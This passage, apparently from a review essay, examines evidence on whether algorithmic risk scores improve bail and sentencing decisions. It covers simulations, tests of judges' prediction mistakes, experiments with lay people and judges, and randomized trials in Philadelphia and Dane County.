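Efforts to limit racial disparities, full jails and bail set too low don't seem to fully explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. Under the algorithm, 90.1 percent of the people in jail would have belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. But when the researchers barred the algorithm from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. Full jails may have forced judges to release people they would have preferred to hold,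 but an algorithm that had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period did about as well. Judges may also have meant to jail the riskiest defendants and set their bail too low, but among people released with no bail at all, the riskiest 1 percent missed court 59.2 percent of the time.

This approach deals with the judges' possible aims one at a time, and someone can always suggest another. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a more general test. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, so their conclusions depend on assuming that all judges weigh mistakes in the same way for every kind of defendant and have equally good private information. Rambachan's test examines each judge separately. It allows the judge to have any private information, and a tolerance for risk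 that varies with certain facts about the defendant, such as race and age. The test looks for any combination of aims and information that would make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

Here is an invented example of a judge who would fail. The defendants are all of the same race and age group, so by assumption she minds a mistake about any of them equally. She releases some of those with the worst records, and 45 percent of them miss court. She also detains some of those with the best records, although lenient judges' results show that at most 20 percent of them would have missed court. If she was willing to accept the risk from the people she released, she had no reason to detain the others. Private information can't justify her decisions, because these rates already reflect whatever information she used.

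*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the city's 25 busiest judges, who had each heard at least 5,000 cases in the sample. It reports the following failure rates.

| What the judge's tolerance for risk may depend on | Failed the test | Failed after correction for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
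| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because about one in 25 judges would be expected to fail by chance when tested at the usual level of statistical significance. The usually cited figure, at least 20 percent, is the lowest in the table and amounts to five judges. The last row addresses the objection about serious charges. About a third of judges failed even when the test allowed them to treat felony defendants more strictly than others. Dividing charges into felonies and lesser offenses is crude, though, because a judge might care about distinctions within each group.

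A judge passes this test if any private information could account for her decisions, whether or not she had it, so the other 80 percent may not predict well either. When Rambachan and Ludwig changed the outcome from missed court dates to any pretrial misconduct, at least 64 percent of the judges failed.

The test can also wrongly fail a judge, as Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge, because it lets a judge's aims depend only on the recorded facts that the researchers choose. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail parents of small children, and those parents miss court more often because they can't find child care. The records don't include the children, so her decisions could look like poor predictions when she was knowingly accepting a higher risk. If researchers allowed every fact to influence a judge's aims, no judge could fail, so they have to assume something about what judges are entitled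 to care about. Rambachan's assumption is much weaker than the ones it replaced, and a fifth of the judges still failed the test.

### Replacing some decisions or all of them

Rambachan and Ludwig also divided defendants into ten groups by predicted risk to see where judges failed. For every judge who failed, the largest violation was in the two safest or two riskiest groups. Every judge passed when tested on only the middle six groups. The judges who failed had underreacted to risk, treating very low-risk and very high-risk defendants too much alike. For at least three-quarters of those judges, the largest violation involved Black defendants.

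This result agrees with the earlier finding about high-risk defendants and extends it to low-risk defendants. It also suggests a more limited role for an algorithm. For the judges who had failed the test, Rambachan compared letting a statistical rule decide every case with letting it decide only the cases of defendants in the extreme groups. He scored the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and tried many weights because people disagree about which is worse.

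Replacing only the judges' decisions at the extremes never did worse than the judges and improved the score by up to 20 percent. Replacing all of them had "ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective," according to the published article, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. With some weights, the score was up to 25 percent worse.

A rule could do better by deciding fewer cases, probably because a rule that decides every case discards any useful private information the judges had about defendants in the middle groups, where the judges passed the test. Those defendants are also closer calls, so the rule has less to gain from ranking them better. At the extremes, the evidence shows that the judges were making mistakes, so the rule has much more room to improve on their decisions.

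Rambachan got the 25 percent figure by comparing the worst results for each policy that were consistent with the data, because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. A rule that releases many people whom judges had detained will look bad by that standard, partly because so little is known about them. Full replacement might turn out fine, but the case for it depends on assumptions that the case for the more limited policy doesn't need.

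### Contests between algorithms and lay people

Court records show what judges decided but not what they predicted, and a decision can reflect aims other than predicting risk. Other studies avoid this problem by asking people directly for predictions, but the participants in the best-known ones were members of the public, not judges.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), tested COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They also asked people recruited online to predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, based on a short description with a few facts such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and the pooled answers of 20 participants about 67 percent. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around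 human psychology, cites this as a poor result for a tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and that courts have consulted for over a million defendants.

Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues stopped doing so, the algorithms predicted more accurately than people. Feedback probably helped participants learn how common reoffending was in the group, which is hard to guess and especially easy to overestimate for rare outcomes such as violent crime. The algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions contained more risk factors. Whoever writes a short list has already done part of the prediction by leaving out most of the distractions.

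A bail judge's situation is closer to that of the participants in the harder versions, because she has a long file, a defendant in front of her and only lopsided feedback. But she also has training and years of experience that an online worker lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparisons of human and algorithmic prediction as mixed overall, and they note that experiments make the contest fair by simplifying the task a real judge faces. The tie in Broward County is good evidence that COMPAS was not a very impressive predictor, but much weaker evidence that a judge in a busy courtroom predicts as well as an algorithm.

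### From replacing the judge to advising her

Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations assume that judges always follow the risk tool, but people often cite the results as estimates of what a tool would do for a court. There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice.

The algorithm was more sophisticated than the tools courts use. Its gains were 25 percent larger than those from a logistic regression, the older method behind tools like the PSA. The difference was greatest at the top of the risk range, where there was most to gain. When each method picked out the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, the two agreed on only 30.6 percent of cases. Of the released people whom only the algorithm had picked, 54.4 percent missed court, compared with 40 percent of those whom only the regression had picked. The regression also used more detailed records than the PSA does. The randomized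 trial in Dane County found that following the PSA alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

The New York cases are also old, dating from 2008 to 2013, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that the state substantially changed its bail rules in 2019. If judges can no longer set bail in many of the cases where they used to make mistakes, better predictions in those cases are less useful.

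Judges' compliance with the tool's advice also affects both the kind and the size of the gain. Re-ranking keeps the jail population steady because each additional detention comes with a release. If judges accepted the advice to detain but ignored the advice to release, the court would end up with something like the warning system, with fewer missed court dates but more people in jail, even if the county had bought the tool to reduce its jail population.

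If judges were skeptical of the advice to detain, much of the simulated gain would be lost, because most of it came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released. If Sunstein is right about current offense bias, many of those people faced minor charges. A judge may well believe a shoplifter's very high risk score and still think that nobody should be jailed before trial for shoplifting.

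## Experiments with hypothetical cases

The New York simulations assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's advice. To find out what people do with a risk score, researchers can write a set of hypothetical cases, show the score to a randomly chosen group of participants, and compare their answers with those of the other participants. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the score.

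### Predicting with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's age, race, gender, type of offense, and prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Some participants also saw a score from an algorithm that used all of these facts except race and gender. The algorithm's AUC was 0.67, typical of the tools courts use. Judges had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew how each case turned out.

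Participants earned money for accuracy. The reward for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicted a 30 percent chance of misconduct scored 0.91 if the defendant behaved and 0.51 if he didn't. Under this rule, people earn the most, on average, by giving their honest estimates.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
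|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People who saw the score did better than people who didn't, but they would have done even better by copying it. They got about 59 percent of the possible improvement in reward. On their own 25 cases, 24 percent of them beat the score and 64 percent did worse than it.

Much of what participants learned from the risk score may have been that misconduct is less common than they thought, so part of this improvement may have little to do with telling defendants apart. In the full dataset from which Green and Chen drew the cases, about 30 percent of released defendants missed court or were rearrested. If the cases in the experiment were typical, someone who answered 30 percent every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the participants who had the score. An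 experienced judge presumably has a better idea of how common misconduct is, and might learn less from the score.

The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the score's accuracy had no detectable relationship to how well it had done on their cases. Green and Chen conclude that we can't expect judges to know when to rely on a tool. The ratings are weak evidence for that, since a score's success over 25 cases depends a lot on luck. Stronger evidence is that participants departed from the score in 59 percent of their predictions and did worse than it overall.

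### Large disagreements

The same experiment provides some evidence about whether people resist a score most where it could help most. Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people from the estimate they would otherwise have given, as a share of the distance to the score. For example, suppose people without the score estimate a defendant's risk at 50 percent on average, the score is 20 percent, and people who see it estimate 32 percent. The score has moved estimates 18 of the 30 points, so its influence is 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61.

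The score influenced people more when it was further from their unaided estimates. If the tool has its largest advantage where that gap is large, this is the opposite of what the skepticism hypothesis predicts. But a large gap doesn't prove a large advantage, and these people had no professional pride at stake. There was also an exception: scores lower than people's own estimates had less influence if the defendant had missed court before. People seem to have had trouble accepting a low score for someone who had already missed court, and a judge could plausibly react the same way.

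The influence of the scores also differed by the defendant's race, but only when the scores were higher than people's own estimates. In those cases, the influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

### Advice that rarely changed an answer

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found a much smaller effect in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019). They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on juries, whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered yes or no, saw the answer of a simple statistical model trained on local records, and then answered again. They knew the model was right 68 percent of the time.

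The advice changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. That figure understates its influence, because people had already agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases. They had disagreed with it 1,458 times before seeing the advice and did so 290 fewer times afterward, a drop of about 20 percent. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, which is less than a fifth of the improvement they would have made by always following the program.

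The study's design probably explains some of the difference from Green and Chen's results. Participants answered yes or no, so a person who lowered her estimate substantially, from 80 percent to 60 percent, would still answer yes. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers repeatedly reminded them that the program was often wrong.

The published figures imply that the program was right in about 930 of the disagreements and wrong in about 530. On balance, people switched to its answer in about 20 percent of each group, so the covariance in the gain formula was close to zero. People followed the advice too rarely and showed no sign of knowing when it was right.

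Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that people responded more to advice that a defendant would not reoffend than to advice that he would. But their comparison includes all the cases in which people already agreed with the program. When the two disagreed, people accepted about 26 percent of the program's predictions that a defendant would reoffend and 18 percent of its predictions that he would not. Most of the changed answers were toward leniency only because people had at first predicted reoffending more often than the program did (in 48 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent), so many more of the disagreements involved advice that the defendant would not reoffend. People's initial rate was the more realistic one, since 24 of the 50 defendants reoffended.

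Two follow-up experiments tested ways to make the advice more effective. In one, telling participants the true outcome after every case, which is far more feedback than any judge gets, made no detectable difference. In the other, paying participants for correct answers didn't make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. Under the harshest scheme, participants earned 10 pence for following the advice, regardless of the outcome. If they departed from it, they gained 20 pence when right and lost 50 when wrong. Participants under this scheme changed about 15 percent of their answers and reached 64.5 percent accuracy. Each version had only 20 participants, so none of these results is very secure.

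That scheme resembles the penalties for overrides in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where such penalties never improve decisions. But the model assumes that judges already make the best use of the advice, and these participants fell far short of that. They also had almost no private information that the penalty could lead them to ignore.

### Whether a score makes risk count for more

A judge with a better estimate of risk still has to weigh it against the defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh the two. This is hard to test because a score could lead someone to detain a defendant either by raising their estimate of the risk or by making them less willing to tolerate the same risk. Asking for an estimate before the decision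 would help separate these effects, but it would also make the person think about risk.

Green and Chen therefore asked some people for predictions and others for decisions. Of their 2,140 online participants, 1,040 considered bail cases and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Within each group, some saw a risk score and some didn't. About a quarter predicted risk, and the others decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Green and Chen used the average prediction for each defendant to estimate the risk perceived by the people making decisions. For those who saw the score, they used predictions by others who had also seen it.

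In the bail cases, people who saw the score gave more weight to perceived risk. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention (the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) by 2.39 for people who saw the score and by 1.82 for those who didn't. Seeing the score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 percent and increased it by 8.7 points at 60 percent.

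With the score, people's overall detention rate fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent. In simulations based on these results, the accuracy of bail decisions rose from 57.7 to 60.4 percent, entirely because of the greater weight on risk. Better predictions alone would have left accuracy unchanged. The greater weight on risk also widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 points. Green and Chen object that giving risk more weight amounts to a change in policy that nobody voted for. Someone who thinks the law already requires judges to detain people according to risk might call it an improvement, at least apart from the racial gap.

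The loan results are more worrying, because people became more cautious when they saw the score, and this cancelled the benefit of better predictions. The score reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, so people should have approved many more loans, but they rejected about as many (22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it). At a perceived risk of 30 percent, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7 percent without the score and 18.8 percent with it.

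Another possible explanation for the bail result is that the scores made participants' estimates more alike. The average prediction would then be closer to what each participant believed, and decisions would seem to follow risk more closely even if nobody weighed it differently. Green and Chen say that their data rule out some alternatives, such as greater confidence in the estimates. Greater agreement also wouldn't easily explain the loan result, where people became more cautious at every level of risk.

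Participants didn't seem to notice the change in themselves. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

### Experiments with judges

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a drug case. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information. The poorer man was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and the richer one was a computer technician with a degree. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives these probabilities of a jail or prison sentence.

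| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same information made judges harsher toward the poorer defendant and more lenient toward the richer one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges see poverty as a partial excuse when they think about blame, but as a sign of future crime when they think about risk. If so, these judges changed how much weight they gave to blame, which the tool doesn't measure, much as Green and Chen's participants changed how they weighed risk.

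The two effects almost exactly cancel out. In an experiment that ignored the defendant's wealth, the chance of incarceration would have been about 53 percent with or without the risk information, and researchers might have concluded that judges paid no attention to it. Small average effects in real courts could hide similar offsetting effects.

I would still want to see the result repeated.

The experiment had only about 85 judges per version, and the researchers hadn't expected the effects to run in opposite directions. They deliberately chose a borderline case, in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence. They acknowledge that the effects are probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges know much more about each case.

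*What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) found a smaller effect. In the experiment, 139 judges, nearly all American, read about a teenager who had pleaded guilty to theft. In one version, he had a history of violence, trouble at school and a suspected gang affiliation. In the other, he had a job, a commitment to school and a close family. Half of the descriptions also mentioned a risk tool and its rating, which was high in the first version and low in the second.

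The rating made no significant difference to where judges would place the high-risk boy. With the rating, 56 percent recommended a group home or custody, compared with 49 percent without it. It had more influence on the programs they recommended. With the rating, 96 percent wanted intensive programs for him, compared with 79 percent without it, and their recommendations varied less. The weak effect on placement isn't surprising, because the rating only confirmed what the description already made obvious. A rating the judges didn't expect would have been a better test of whether ratings influence them. Only 9.2 percent of the invited judges responded, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject.

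### Judges thinking aloud

These experiments compare judges' answers but can't show how judges reach them. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting judges to talk through invented bail cases over video. All eight worked in districts that used the PSA, and they averaged 16 years on the bench.

After each decision, the researchers showed the judge what would have changed the tool's recommendation. For example, an explanation might show that the recommendation would have been more lenient if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two. This was meant to help judges decide whether a single fact deserved so much weight. The judges initially thought the defendant's record had changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.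 Better training for the last four judges made no difference to their decisions. However, one judge said he might trust the tool less if one small change moved the recommendation several steps.

The judges' comments about the PSA itself are more relevant to courts that use it without explanations. Most said they looked mainly at the charge and the defendant's record. One thought the tool was useless in domestic violence cases, and another said she would probably detain people accused of sexual offenses whatever it recommended. A third didn't understand why a young man with no record had scored 2 for new arrest instead of 1. The likely reason was the man's age. The judge's distrust came from a misunderstanding, so it isn't evidence that he knew something the tool had missed.

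Another judge said he accepted recommendations at either end of the scale and examined the individual risk factors more closely in the middle. In New York, judges made their clearest mistakes at the extremes, so this habit might let the tool influence decisions where it is most useful. But he also said that defendants at the top of the scale had many risk factors, which suggests that he was following the tool where he already agreed with it. He didn't say what he does when someone who looks harmless gets a high score, which is the more important question. People's accounts of their own reasoning are also unreliable, and judges may have reasons to play down a tool's influence.

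One judge believed that the court had asked him to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the tool. But judges had been told in training that they kept full discretion, and that researchers could not evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. Judges can evidently feel more pressure to follow a recommendation than the people who introduce it intend.

### What written cases leave out

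Most of the larger experiments used lay people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that judges' experiences of risk assessment tools and local attitudes to bail vary, which would make the effect of advice harder to isolate. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) suggests that lay people's predictions can at least serve as a benchmark for experts. Neither argument shows that judges would respond to advice as lay people do. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which people with more expertise were less willing to take advice, so lay experiments may overstate a score's influence in court. In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found substantial gaps in knowledge of how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary between individuals and settings.

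The stakes are also tiny. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the worst possible prediction cost a participant eight cents. Nobody went to jail because of it, and participants faced no public blame for a defendant's crime. If fear of blame affects which advice judges accept, an experiment without blame can't detect that effect. A 20-minute task also can't show how a judge uses a score at the end of a long list of hearings, or after a year of seeing scores every day.

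The lay experiments are also unfair to people because participants saw almost nothing beyond the facts that the algorithm used, so they had little chance to correct it with information it lacked. Under those conditions, departing from the score will usually be a mistake. A judge, however, may depart from it because a police report describes a threat to a witness, and these experiments provide almost no evidence about how often such departures are right.

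## Randomized trials in bail courts

Trials in working courtrooms avoid many of the limits of experiments with hypothetical cases. Philadelphia ran one in the early 1980s, and Dane County, Wisconsin, later ran one with the PSA. In both places, judges who saw a recommendation made decisions closer to it. Researchers did not find that the judges made fewer mistakes in either place, although both trials could easily have missed a modest improvement.

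### Philadelphia's bail guidelines

The National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, a report by the criminologists Goldkamp and Gottfredson (1984), describes how a committee of Philadelphia judges worked with researchers to design a grid for setting bail. They first studied 4,800 of the court's past decisions. One side of the grid ranked the charge on 15 levels of severity. The other sorted defendants into five risk groups, using points for facts that had predicted missed court dates or new arrests. Each of the 75 cells contained a suggested decision: release without cash bail, a range of cash amounts, or a range from release to a low cash amount.

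The judges wanted the grid to include the charge because they cared about how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it was. They thought it would be worse to be wrong about a low-risk man accused of rape than about a high-risk man accused of helping to run an illegal lottery. To set the cash ranges, they started with the bail amounts the court had set for similar defendants and adjusted them for how those defendants had behaved, so the grid reflected the court's past practice as well as predictions of risk.

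The researchers randomly chose eight of the court's 22 judges to use the guidelines and another eight to set bail as usual. None of the 16 had volunteered. Between January 1981 and March 1982, the researchers collected 120 cases from each judge, 20 in each of six categories of charge. Judges using the guidelines could depart from the suggested range, but were asked to note a reason on the form when they did.

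Goldkamp and Gottfredson randomized judges instead of cases because a judge who saw the grid in some cases might remember it in the others. But there were only 16 judges, and they differed a lot. Among the guidelines judges, the share of released defendants who missed court ranged from 8 to 19 percent, so chance differences between the two groups of judges could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. One of the eight guidelines judges misunderstood the procedure, setting bail first and then checking the grid to see whether he had departed from it. The main results exclude him, but including him makes little difference.

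| | Guidelines judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions within the guidelines | 76% | 57% |
| Released without cash bail | 44.3% | 43.9% |
| Median cash bail, where set | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Held for more than a day | 27.0% | 27.4% |
| Missed court, among those released | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| Rearrested, among those released | 9.8% | 10.8% |

The other judges never saw the grid, so the 57 percent is how often ordinary practice happened to agree with it. Compared with that baseline, judges given the guidelines departed from the grid about 44 percent less often. The reduction was similar across the grid, at 44 percent where it suggested release, 50 percent in the borderline cells and 43 percent where it suggested cash bail.

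If judges were especially reluctant to accept the grid's suggestions about the most dangerous defendants, the last figure should have been clearly the smallest. It wasn't, which is mild evidence against the idea that judges resist a tool most where it would help most. The evidence is only mild because the cash cells included people with serious charges as well as people with high risk scores, and the researchers didn't measure where the grid's predictions were better than the judges' own.

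### More consistent bail, similar misconduct

Overall, the guidelines judges released and detained almost the same shares of defendants as their colleagues, because differences by type of charge offset each other. They released more people without cash bail when the charge was a first-degree misdemeanor (69 percent, compared with 57 percent) and fewer when it was a second-degree felony (18 percent, compared with 30 percent).

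The lower cash bail amounts didn't reduce detention either. Philadelphia released defendants who deposited 10 percent of their bail, but those detained by judges using the guidelines often had low bail that they still couldn't or didn't pay. About 35 percent of them had bail of $1,000 or less, compared with 22 percent of the other judges' detainees.

The clearest change was that bail amounts became more consistent. Their variance, a measure of their spread around the average, was about half as large under the guidelines. For the most serious felonies, the middle half of bail amounts spanned $3,650 among judges with the guidelines and $9,350 among the others. Judges with the guidelines treated similar defendants more alike, which matters for fairness whether or not it prevents crime.

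Misconduct hardly differed between the groups. The margin of error is about three percentage points in either direction if we treat each case as independent, and the small number of judges makes the true margin wider. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest improvement or deterioration.

But there is good reason to doubt that the improvement was large. In Goldkamp and Gottfredson's analysis of bail amounts, the risk groups accounted for about 6 percent of the variation, over and above the charge, both among guidelines judges and among judges who had never seen the groups. The charge accounted for 29 percent among guidelines judges and 24 percent among the others. So the guidelines judges had become more consistent, but risk seems to have influenced them no more than before.

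Goldkamp and Gottfredson suspected that the grid was flawed, and at some charge levels it barely distinguished defendants by risk. For the two least serious levels, the suggested decision was release for every risk group. At the most serious level, the suggested bail was $2,000 to $7,500 for the safest defendants and $3,000 to $10,000 for the riskiest, so a judge could set bail at $5,000 for both and still follow the guidelines. Charge severity and risk were also only weakly correlated (about 0.15), so treating charges more consistently would do little to sort defendants by risk.

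Besides risk, the guidelines showed judges how the court usually treated each level of charge, and much of the change in their decisions may have come from that. This weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that judges who moved toward the guidelines can't have been balancing all their aims correctly before. If a judge lowers bail for robbery because she learns that her colleagues set it lower, that doesn't show she used to misjudge risk.

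The judges' reasons for departing from the grid also raise doubts about how well they understood it. Judges gave reasons for about two-thirds of their departures. The most common were the defendant's criminal record, history of court appearances and current charge, all of which the grid had already used to set the suggested range. Some judges may have counted the same facts twice. Others may have thought the grid gave an extreme record too little weight, since it assigned the same points for three missed court dates as for 20.

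Philadelphia's court adopted the guidelines for all its judges in the spring of 1982. Goldkamp and Rely Vîlcicã (2009) argue that the bail reform movement that began in the 1960s fell short because it failed to engage judges, and they discuss Philadelphia's judge-centered guidelines as an alternative. Judges may well have been more willing to follow the grid because their colleagues had helped design it. The trial can't confirm this, because no comparison group received a grid written by outsiders.

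### The trial in Dane County

The researchers in Dane County randomized cases instead of judges, and the judge received the PSA only when the case number ended in an even digit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. About 18 percent of the defendants missed court, 25 percent were accused of a new crime, and 5 percent were accused of a new violent crime.

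Cash bail is an imperfect proxy for jail. Some defendants pay it and go home, even though Wisconsin has no bail bond industry and they must deposit the specified amount with the court themselves. Others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities or another criminal justice agency has asked for a hold. The judge can also order drug testing, monitoring or staying away from someone, which the analysis does not include.

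| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 cases | 335 cases |
| Judge set cash bail in those cases | 149 (43%) | 173 (52%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 599 cases | 613 cases |
| Judge gave a signature bond in those cases | 510 (85%) | 543 (89%) |
| Agreement in all cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The rise in agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Disagreements fell by just under a fifth, about as much as with the advice in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment with lay people, and far less than with the guidelines in Philadelphia. The judge's total use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 percent of cases, because more cash bail for some defendants offset more signature bonds for others.

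When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge rejected it about half the time. These rejections are a problem only if the PSA was right in enough of those cases, which is much harder to find out than how often the judge disagreed.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

Here, a false positive is a defendant who gets cash bail but would have behaved on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count these defendants in either half of the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that one can still calculate the difference in their number between the two halves.

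A harmless defendant, as the term is used here, is one who would have behaved on a signature bond. Case numbers are unrelated to how people behave, so both halves of the trial should contain the same share of harmless defendants, apart from chance. Each harmless defendant receives either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If fewer of them receive signature bonds when the judge sees the PSA, that many more must receive cash bail. Researchers can't observe the false positives, but they can infer the increase from the fall in correct releases, which they can observe.

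Suppose a trial had 1,000 cases in each half and these invented results.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 600 | 590 |
| Released and missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 280 |

We can see directly that false negatives fall by 20 per 1,000 cases. False positives rise by 10, because ten fewer harmless people are released. We don't know how many false positives there were to begin with, but the increase is the same whatever the starting number. If 700 of every 1,000 defendants are harmless, false positives rose from 100 to 110, and if 800 are harmless, they rose from 200 to 210. Either way, the tool has prevented a net 10 errors per 1,000 cases.

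Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let ℓ be the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a false negative. The change in total harm is

(change in false negatives) − ℓ × (change in correct releases)

In the example, this comes to −20 + 10ℓ, so the tool does more good than harm if ℓ is below 2. Someone who thinks unnecessary cash bail is more than twice as bad as a missed court date should prefer the judge without the tool.

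The argument requires that the PSA affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a man that he had scored badly, and he then took more care to come to court, the difference between the groups would no longer reflect only the judge's decisions. The argument also requires that seeing the PSA in one case not influence the judge's decisions in other cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests partly to make the second assumption more believable, and they cite evidence from Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis that is consistent with it.

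A subtler problem with this definition of an error is that it counts cash bail as the right decision for a defendant who would miss court whether he was released on a signature bond or paid cash bail, even though cash bail prevents nothing in his case. Imai and colleagues had tried to separate such people from those whose misconduct cash bail would prevent, which is closer to what a court wants to know. But this requires stronger assumptions, because it means guessing how each person would behave under both decisions.

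### Whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the total error rate when the judge saw the PSA, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They found no significant change in false positives or false negatives either. The same was true when they analyzed men and women separately, and white and non-white defendants separately.

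They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement of realistic size. Suppose the PSA's only effect was to bring 5.6 percent more decisions into line with its recommendations. If the recommendation was right in all of those cases, the error rate would fall by 5.6 percentage points. If it was right in 60 percent of them, the error rate would fall by only 1.1 points, because the other 40 percent would be new mistakes.

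By comparison, a simple calculation for two groups of this size gives a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points in either direction, depending on the outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which should make the margin somewhat smaller. Even so, a tool that gave moderately good advice and changed so few decisions would probably produce a null result in this trial. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of the PSA than against a small one.

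The researchers also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and those where it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the decisions in either group. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the judge was good at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones, although such a skill would be hard to detect in so few cases.

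### The PSA against the judge

The trial had no third group in which decisions followed the PSA's recommendations alone. But the PSA's recommendation is known for every case, so researchers can calculate a range for how well those decisions would have turned out.

In the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation for 284 defendants. The judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and we know how those people behaved. If 45 of them missed court and the other 150 didn't, following the PSA would have avoided 45 false negatives but added 150 false positives, a net 105 more errors than the judge made for this group.

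The remaining 89 people received cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond, and we don't know how they would have behaved on one. If all 89 would have come to court, the PSA would have avoided 89 of the judge's false positives but still made 16 more errors than the judge overall. If none would have come, it would have made 194 more. The PSA's error rate would therefore be between 2 and 21 percentage points higher than the judge's.

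Only the figures 45 and 150 are invented. The real analysis also uses the other half of the trial to narrow the range. When judges saw the PSA, more of the people the PSA recommended for signature bonds received them, so researchers know more about how such people behave. Because the trial was randomized, researchers can apply that knowledge to both groups.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions for all three outcomes. False negatives generally did not differ significantly. The total error rate under the recommendations was significantly higher for new violent crimes. Their detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that it was also significantly higher for missed court dates.

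The gap was particularly large for non-white defendants, for whom the PSA alone had significantly higher total error rates on both new crimes and new violent crimes.

Much of the PSA's apparent disadvantage in these results may be due to how strict its recommendations were. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the unaided judge set it in 25 percent. A stricter decision-maker will usually have more false positives, even if she is just as good at telling which defendants are riskier.

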